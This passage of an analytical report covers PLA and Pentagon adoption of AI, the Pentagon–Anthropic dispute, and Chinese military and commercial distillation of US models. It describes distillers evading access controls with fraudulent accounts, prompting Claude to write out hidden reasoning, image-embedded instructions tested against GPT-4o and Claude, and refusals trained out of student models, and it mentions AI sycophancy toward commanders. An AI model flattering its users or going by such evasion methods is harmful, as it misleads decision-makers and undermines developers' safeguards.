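The PLA also tells its officers to keep machines in a subordinate role. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, for combinations of keywords. Articles that gave the commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, all articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and those linking AI with command roughly tripled.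 The share of AI articles with this message rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%, so most of the increase comes from the newspaper writing more about AI. Lim takes the results as evidence of the PLA's official commitment, not of what officers privately believe.

In June 2026 the newspaper warned more specifically about AI models' tendency to flatter their users. Models do this partly because developers train them on human ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers they like. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports the newspaper's fear that such a model would confirm a choice the commander had already made and ignore the alternatives. Every army should worry about this, but the danger is greater in one where subordinates already falsify reports to please their superiors. The newspaper also wrote that the PLA was rapidly bringing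 generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. This claim comes from an official newspaper, but the PLA had less reason to boast in a warning.

Party control of information also slows adoption. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers behind the procurement studies, told Military Times that the government fears what AI might use or generate, because it could contradict Xi or party ideology. A model that summarises foreign news for a headquarters will eventually produce something that contradicts the party line. Filtering out such material is simple for a chatbot, but in intelligence work it may remove information the commander needs.

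Inexperience may nevertheless push the PLA towards AI, since its leaders hope that decision aids will make up for weak officers. Bresnick and two colleagues add, according to The Decoder's summary of their article, that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. Lim connects this distrust with the purges and sees both as ways for Xi to keep control of an army whose competence he doubts, which would explain why Xi tolerates so many empty posts.

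This argument explains why the PLA wants AI better than it explains how the PLA would use it successfully. The PLA has not fought since its war with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, so it has few records of its own from which a model could learn what works in combat, and its officers have little experience against which to check the model's advice. A leader who distrusts his generals and wants AI to watch them could still shorten the last step by ordering its use before anyone has shown that it works, but the PLA might then use it badly.

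### American forces on the same steps

The United States has already used a frontier model in a war. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays the BBC's reporting that analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone video. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. According to the BBC's sources, Claude also supported operations against Iran. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

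These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but several news organisations have reported the use in Iran, and the Pentagon's efforts to remove Claude confirm that it was in the system. There is no comparable evidence for the PLA.

American forces have data from decades of operations abroad, but they fought mostly insurgents and smaller powers, so the data may help less against Chinese ships and aircraft. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A single platform for the whole department makes the next model quicker to adopt, because the model needs one set of connections instead of ten. By September 2026, the Pentagon had also begun deploying across the department frontier models adapted for military work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads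 off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

The evidence on testing and trust is less favorable. Bloomberg reported that an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 123 children, and that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. In Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called that account inaccurate and thought human error likely, but deferred to an official report that had not yet appeared. Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Like the 48-second claim from Xi'an, this comes from someone promoting the system. If it is roughly true, one person has about 14 seconds to plan each strike, which leaves hardly any time to notice that a building is a school.

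American forces therefore seem to have gone further than the PLA towards relying on AI in combat, and they may have gone too far.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. According to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic but gave his own department six months to replace its tools. OpenAI soon announced its own deal, which it claimed contained the limits Anthropic had wanted.

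The Pentagon missed its deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in October, a week before it announced that it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former Pentagon official, said the delay showed that such tools are hard to remove once they are part of a larger system. According to Sankar, Maven now runs on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said the change did not disrupt operations, though his company made the change and has an interest in saying it went well.

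The courts have split because the government relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. The court also cited tasks that the model had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases.

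Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court does not appear to have decided by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018.

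The exclusion stands until then. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the Pentagon's announcement that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 20 November, its technology chief, Emil Michael, was asked whether the department used Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic forbids. Unlike the announcement, his answer leaves room for some other use.

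The Pentagon lost months of work and access to a leading developer because of the dispute, but other American companies could take that developer's place. A PLA unit that runs an open-weight model on its own server would avoid such a dispute, but replacing the model inside a larger system would still be slow, as Kahn describes.

### How long each side takes

No public record covers a PLA system's full path from a model's release to routine use, so an estimate of how long this takes in China has to combine known dates for a few steps with assumptions. The figures below are for a command or intelligence aid built on a Chinese open-weight model.

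| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's release to the PLA's request | 2–4 | DeepSeek requests of March and May 2025 |
| Bidding and contract | 1–3 | Assumption |
| Delivery | 3–6 | Deadlines in many PLA requests |
| Data, integration, testing and training | 6–18 | Assumption |

The steps add up to between 12 and 31 months. The PLA can adopt office and medical software much faster, since it was reportedly using DeepSeek for non-combat work within about two months of R1's release. The estimate does not apply to sonar classifiers or the Qinzhou's algorithm, which do not depend on the release of a general-purpose model.

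Three to twelve months seems a reasonable estimate of the time the United States needs to bring a new model into use on an existing platform such as Maven. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's Mythos models. The first of these dates from about April 2026, so that access came within six months at most. Replacing Claude took between seven and eight months, including removing it. The lower end of the range is a guess, because early access by some staff is not the same as routine use.

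The American range assumes a platform that already carries language models, while the Chinese range assumes a unit building such a system for the first time. The American government began using Anthropic's tools in 2024, and the first reported combat operations with them came one to two years later, in early 2026, so the first American introduction took about as long as the estimate for China. Much of the American advantage may come from having started earlier, and the PLA's delay could fall if it gets equipment that lets it swap models easily, which its recent notices suggest it wants.

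On these figures, the PLA is probably several months to a year and a half slower than the US military, though the ranges meet at twelve months, so the fastest Chinese units could match the slowest American ones. The PLA also starts about seven months later because of the capability gap. Between 7 and 21 months of the Chinese total is assumed, and the American range relies on unnamed officials and a contractor. If false test reports are common, some PLA systems may be listed as in service when nobody uses them, and the true delay would be longer than published dates suggest.

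## Direct use of US models by Chinese military researchers

Before PLA buyers turned to DeepSeek, researchers at several Chinese military institutions worked with American models. Some downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama and adapted it. Others used closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic to generate training data for their own small models. Their papers and patent applications are the most direct evidence that American models have contributed to Chinese military research, though nearly all describe experiments or designs rather than systems in service.

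### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military intelligence. Its developers came from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and from two civilian universities. They described it in a June 2024 paper, and Pomfret and Pang's Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* brought it to wider attention that November.

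The team started from a version of Llama with 13 billion weights, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and give reliable answers to people planning operations, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

The ChatBIT researchers disclosed very little about their tests. According to Pomfret and Pang, they claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether ChatBIT was in use. *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*, in Tom's Hardware, says instead that ChatBIT itself performed at about 90% of GPT-4's level. That doesn't follow if the tests comparing ChatBIT with those models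 differed from the tests comparing them with GPT-4. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue could beat a stronger general model on military questions and still be much worse at everything else.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning takes far less data than pretraining, which Meta had already done. Still, so few examples probably did more to change how the model answered than to add to its knowledge. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) cites a warning in the developers' own paper that current language models invent too many facts for direct use in open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information.

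Llama's licence prohibited military use and espionage, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban once a model had been downloaded, and it could learn of a breach only if the researchers published their work or somebody leaked it. Meta also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. The model was outdated, but Meta also had reason to play down the case because it wanted to keep publishing its weights.

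### American models in patents and tenders

Haver's study, which Recorded Future published in June 2025, covers the PLA's use of generative AI in intelligence work more broadly. It draws on military newspapers, research papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' claims, and grades its conclusions by likelihood. Haver judges it "very likely" that the PLA and the defence industry have adapted foreign and Chinese language models, including models from Meta and OpenAI, to build intelligence tools. Haver considers it only "likely" that they have bought generative AI for intelligence work, and leaves open how far the PLA will build it into that work. Haver does not test the technical claims and warns that people who build or sell such tools tend to exaggerate.

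A June 2024 application from the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute is the clearest sign, among the patent applications Haver describes, that PLA researchers used a closed American model. The institute wanted to turn political and economic news into structured lists of events for strategic analysis, and its application discusses fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface. Since the news came from the open internet, the institute could have sent it to an American company without revealing secrets. Another application, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, repeatedly refers to two small Meta models for handling satellite images.

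A patent application can also name models that the applicant has not used. In September 2024, another institute of the academy applied for a patent on summarising open-source intelligence. The application mentions GPT-4 and Claude, but also Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models that Google DeepMind never released to the public. The institute cannot have used those three and probably listed well-known models as examples, so the mention of Claude is poor evidence that anyone there used it.

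In August 2024, a research institute of the state shipbuilding company issued a tender for a data-processing tool with an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. But other developers, including DeepSeek, copy the format of OpenAI's API so that customers can switch models without rewriting their software. A tool with such an interface might therefore never contact OpenAI.

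### The 2026 review of papers

In July 2026, Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers and published his own account in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

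The figure of 80 covers distillation in general, not only distillation from American models. The full Reuters text, carried by MyJoyOnline, describes a National University of Defense Technology project to shrink an image-processing model so that drones can analyse video when communications fail. It also describes a target-recognition model that the Academy of Military Science ran on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Reuters names no American teacher model in either case. Cheung writes that most research on distillation for public security, such as models for street cameras, seems to have used Chinese teachers. Neither account gives the number of papers with American teachers, but together they describe three military-linked cases in which the teacher is named.

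PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted a program that writes one-sentence descriptions of computer code, which help programmers maintain software they did not write. ChatGPT can do this, but its users have to send their code to an outside company. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu et al., 2025) therefore trained a small open-source model on descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Training adjusted the small model's weights to make its description of each piece of code more like GPT-3.5's. The resulting model has 350 million weights, less than 3% as many as ChatBIT, and can run on a closed network. According to Cheung, the researchers found no significant difference between its descriptions and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision.

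Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to write training examples for a program that sorts texts into categories. They proposed using the program to monitor social media and moderate content, which is closer to censorship than to war. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China. Neither Reuters nor Cheung explains how the researchers got access to the model.

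The third case is *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏* ("Knowledge distillation of large language models based on chain of thought"), a 2024 paper by Li, Pu and colleagues. Four of its five authors worked at Xidian University and the other at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They trained a small model on a larger model's reasoning steps as well as its answers. Cheung identifies the larger model as OpenAI's InstructGPT and reports that the team collected eight responses to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. The abstract describes common-sense and mathematical reasoning but no military task.

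| Work | Purpose | US model and its role | Reported result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Answering military intelligence questions | Llama 13B, adapted | Better than some models "roughly 90%" as capable as GPT-4, on an undefined measure | Research model; use unknown |
| War Research Institute | Turning news into lists of events | GPT-3.5 Turbo, for fine-tuning | Fast, cheap labelling, by its own claim | Patent application |
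| Unit 96941 | Describing code on closed networks | GPT-3.5, teacher | Student about as good as teacher | Published experiment |
| North University of China | Sorting social media texts | Claude 3 Haiku, writing training data | No score in Cheung or Reuters | Published experiment; monitoring use proposed |
| Xidian University and the People's Armed Police | Reasoning in small models | InstructGPT, teacher | Large improvement, by the team's account | Published experiment |

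### Checking the reports against the papers

Reuters writes that Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, but the paper's abstract mentions no military code. The researchers wanted a small model because many organisations cannot show their code to outsiders, so they are unlikely to have sent secret code to OpenAI. They probably used GPT-3.5 to describe ordinary code and intended the small student model for sensitive code.

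The unit may not have used GPT-3.5 directly. The abstract of its paper follows, almost sentence by sentence, that of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), a study from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. The teacher model, GPT-3.5, and the size of the student model are also the same. Su and McMillan collected 2.15 million descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written for pieces of open-source Java code, trained student models of several sizes on them, and released their code and the details of their method. The PLA researchers could have repeated the experiment with their own OpenAI account, or they could have reused American material that was already public. If they reused public material, OpenAI could not have stopped them by closing an account.

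The two accounts also differ on what Unit 96941 is. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's units have cover numbers beginning with 96. Both could be right, since a missile force also needs intelligence and cyber specialists, but the journal gives only the unit's number and a Beijing address.

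Three of Cheung's endnotes also seem to have been swapped during editing. The note for the Claude case cites a paper on attacks against image-reading models in military command systems. A paper on classifying text with limited hardware, whose title does fit the Claude case, is cited for a sentence about the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and a third paper, on watermarks, is also in the wrong place. This doesn't make the findings false, but the authors' names in those passages are unreliable. Cheung also reports that some papers study how to hide distillation, though one of the papers cited is, judging by its title, about tampering with a jointly trained model.

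### Whether the papers show dependence

The papers show that Chinese military researchers used American models or their outputs, and that this probably helped. A model can write thousands of training examples in a day, which would take people weeks. But the papers are weak evidence that the researchers needed American models.

The teacher models were old by the time the papers appeared. InstructGPT dates from January 2022, GPT-3.5 from later that year and Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. Cheung attributes this to publication delays of one to two years at Chinese journals, which mean that recent papers describe experiments with the models of 2023 and 2024. In Cheung's view, the papers therefore show the minimum that the PLA can do, and researchers may since have moved on to stronger teacher models.

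The delay explains the age of the teacher models, but not why the researchers used small ones. Anthropic released the much stronger Claude 3 Opus in the same month as Haiku, and OpenAI had offered GPT-4 since March 2023. The researchers may have chosen the weaker models because they were cheaper or easier to reach from China. Either way, they got publishable results without the best American model of the time.

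Chinese open-weight models could now do the same work. Unit 96941 could run a model such as R1-70B on its own server to describe the unit's code, instead of distilling GPT-3.5. Researchers at North University could use Qwen to write their artificial examples. If OpenAI and Anthropic had blocked every Chinese military user at the start of 2026, these projects would have lost some convenience but probably little else.

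Cheung reasonably replies that the published papers are probably "the tip of the iceberg". Chinese institutions have good reasons to hide such work, because it undermines the official message of technological self-reliance and may break the American companies' terms. Some of it surely stays secret. But secret projects could just as well use Chinese models, which raise fewer security problems. Cheung also concludes that distillation from Western models plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI.

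No published case shows a PLA unit gaining frontier-level reasoning by copying the reasoning of a US model. Such a case would make the argument for dependence much stronger, because reasoning is expensive to develop and American laboratories clearly lead in it. Cheung told Reuters that military scientists systematically capture the reasoning steps of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. But of the three cases with a named American teacher model, only the Xidian paper is about copying reasoning steps, and its teacher model, InstructGPT, reasons poorly by today's standards.

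Chinese models are a poor substitute, however, for finding weaknesses in US models, because an army learns most by testing the models themselves. Cheung describes how a group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has military links, tested whether instructions hidden in pictures of tanks and warships could mislead GPT-4o and two versions of Claude. The PLA has good reason to look for such weaknesses if it expects to face American systems that use these models, as Maven used Claude. Such tests could help it disrupt American AI even if they did not improve its own.

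### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's developers, soon considered models other than Llama. In December 2024, six months after the ChatBIT paper, Geng and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. According to Haver, the application still mentions Llama, along with BLOOM, a model from an international research project, but also discusses three Chinese models: Zhipu's ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and one from the start-up Baichuan.

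Military contractors also moved towards Chinese models. DataExa, which lists several PLA theatre commands among its clients, announced a "military large model" in 2023 and said that the platform behind it included Llama, BLOOM and ChatGLM. Its September 2024 patent application for fine-tuning such a model used Qwen as the base. Another contractor, TRS, says that it adopted a DeepSeek model in April 2024 and counts the PLA's National Defence University among its customers. The Norinco institute that wanted to train a military model on spies' reports and intercepted signals chose ChatGLM in a patent application dated October 2024 in the patent record (December in Haver's summary). All of this happened before DeepSeek released R1, so Chinese models were already replacing Llama before R1 greatly accelerated the change.

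By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement documents, and significantly fewer to ChatGLM or Qwen. Some of the DeepSeek references were repeated mentions of the same document. The earliest document dates from February 2025, a month before the Anhui unit asked for its cyber range, and may have come from a defence company rather than a PLA unit. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* describes a quick switch from Western and open-source AI to DeepSeek, while American firms were cracking down on Chinese use of their models.

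Chinese buyers had other reasons to switch. DeepSeek's R1 was free, worked well in Chinese and came with no American ban on military use. Some researchers also distrusted American models on political grounds. Haver cites a paper from China's main police university which warns that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Chinese military researchers now also regard Chinese models as worth protecting. MyJoyOnline reports that in January 2026 a group at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed defences against distillation.

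The change may be less complete than it appears from the documents. China has tightened control over information about military purchases, and after the publicity about ChatBIT, researchers had good reason not to name an American model. Some Chinese products also still contain Llama, including the version of R1 at the Central Theatre Command's hospital. The PLA could avoid Llama by choosing a version of R1 built on Qwen, but that version would still benefit from American models if Alibaba trained Qwen partly on their outputs.

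## How Chinese AI companies learn from US models' outputs

The dated PLA procurement notices that name a language model mention five families: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused the developers of all five of training on the outputs of American models. If the agencies are right, a PLA unit that installs Qwen or Kimi benefits indirectly from American work. The companies distil on a far larger scale than the military researchers who experimented with GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, so they are probably the main route from American models to the PLA.

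This route is slower than some accusers suggest. Anthropic claims in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that a government controlling a new model could field its military capabilities "in weeks, not years". The published dates suggest 12 to 31 months for a PLA command or intelligence aid. Anthropic also describes DeepSeek models as "deployed" to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but the known notices only request such systems.

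### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It collects 50,000 pieces of open-source code with known bugs and writes a prompt for each, asking an American model to find, explain and fix the bugs. A program sends the prompts and stores the answers, perhaps several for each prompt. The laboratory then runs tests on each repaired piece of code and throws away the answers that fail, along with duplicates and refusals. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the remaining answers.

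Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write what the American model, the teacher, wrote. Let x be the prompt and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the teacher's answer. Let q be the probability that the student gives to a token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative log-probability of the teacher's answer under the student:

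L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student assigns the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. Training changes the student's weights a little at a time to lower the total loss over all the stored answers.

A laboratory that distils its own model can do better, because it can see the teacher's probability p for every token v in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens or more. The student then tries to match all of them:

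L(full) = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%. A student model trained on the teacher's text gets only "Canberra", while one trained on the full probabilities can also learn that "Sydney" is the most likely mistake and that "banana" is almost impossible. Google researchers introduced distillation from full probabilities in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

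Through a paid interface, a developer can train a student model only on the teacher's text. Some interfaces have also supplied probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but not for the whole vocabulary. Training without the full probabilities is less efficient but still possible. If the developer draws many answers at random from the teacher, the average loss on the text approaches the loss on the full probabilities, so more exchanges can make up for the missing probabilities.

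Developers of closed reasoning models usually hide much of the model's intermediate reasoning too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. These steps may not match what Claude actually computed, but a student model can still learn from them if they lead to the right answer.

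According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to produce scores for reinforcement learning, and distillers use Claude to create tens of thousands of practice tasks for a student model. In these cases, the student model learns from its own attempts instead of copying Claude's answers. Anthropic counts these uses as distillation too.

A student model also doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's restrictions. If the stored answers are about ordinary programming, they contain few refusals, so the student learns to program without learning which requests its teacher would refuse. This matters less for the PLA than for criminals, because an army with the student's weights could train the refusals away.

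### The accusations of February 2026

In a memo sent to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security, an American law and policy forum, reports that OpenAI's memo accused DeepSeek employees of finding ways past access restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

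Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February, attributing over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. The table shows each company's share and an estimated token count, based on an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Tokens, if 2,000 per exchange | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | 26 billion | Coding and tool use by agents |
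| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | 6.8 billion | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | 0.3 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

DeepSeek, the company PLA buyers name most often, accounts for about 1% of the exchanges. It may have relied more on OpenAI's models or asked for less. Its prompts included requests for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects the Chinese government censors.

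Anthropic explained how it identified the companies but published no account records. It compared internet addresses and details attached to the requests, and some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during that activity, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

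These details make it likely that the three companies used Claude heavily and against Anthropic's rules. They are weaker evidence of how much of the traffic went into training. The US agencies write that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, and an engineer fixing code can look much like one collecting examples of fixed code to train a model. Anthropic relies on patterns to distinguish the two, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would be normal for a busy programmer, so the case that the companies were collecting training data depends on the accounts' combined activity.

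Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with these companies. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports and used its findings to argue for them. It argued that Chinese progress would look less impressive if people knew how much of it came from American models. Anthropic has an interest in presenting distillation as the explanation for its rivals' success, though this does not make the counts false.

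### The White House and Kimi K3

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo to government departments that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. TechRadar reports that the State Department then told its diplomats, in a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to raise the matter with foreign governments.

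Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and on several benchmarks, including programming, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* ("White House accuses Chinese creators of the most powerful open AI model, Kimi K3"). On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. He cited US government information and described an internal Moonshot platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models.

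*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot made K3 out of Fable, because nobody pretrains a model of that size in two weeks. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had several weeks, and the accusation makes sense if it concerns post-training. A company with a nearly finished model could collect Fable's answers and fine-tune on them in that time, and MiniMax needed only a day to switch teacher models.

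Several researchers called the accusations "political" or "reckless" in posts that Shen collected, partly because nobody had published the evidence. Braden Hancock is among the researchers who doubt that distillation could account for K3's abilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The benchmark results give them some support, because if K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on programming, it is unlikely to be merely imitating them. A student model can become somewhat better than its teacher if careful filtering leaves only the teacher's successes in the training data. But a clear lead on several tests suggests that Moonshot added work of its own or trained K3 on the outputs of a stronger model, such as Fable.

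### The September advisory

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies write that the six companies took billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

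The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, and Alibaba used American models to improve Qwen's software engineering and customer-service dialogue. They also say that by mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

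The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled does not match the dates they give. They say the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and at most three of the twelve existed by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini". Two others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating, but the list is still poor evidence about the original R1.

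Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot would have needed no fraudulent account to use it.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek probably paid very little for that data. At 2,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic found would have cost about $15,000 even at Fable's price. The objection is stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent to develop the models DeepSeek learned from. DeepSeek avoided some of that expense, but nobody has shown how much.

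### Beijing's answer

Days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in a statement that CSET has translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. Deutsche Welle quotes the ministry as alleging double standards and saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington imposed sanctions. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai also describes the April memo as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

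The countercharge has some merit. Fortune reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to an OpenAI statement cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Thinking Machines' case differs from the Chinese ones because Moonshot publishes its weights for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude and does not sell access to it in China. The American companies can therefore reasonably complain about broken contracts and false accounts, but their complaint about the technique itself is weaker.

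DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the OpenAI memo, NDTV reported. It had already addressed the issue for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which contains a good deal of text that OpenAI's models generated.

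### Why a small amount of text can matter

At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly what DeepSeek reported for V3. The 2,000-token figure is uncertain because an agent working through a large program can use far more, but even ten times as many tokens would come to only 2%. This would be far too little text to teach a new model grammar, history and chemistry from the beginning.

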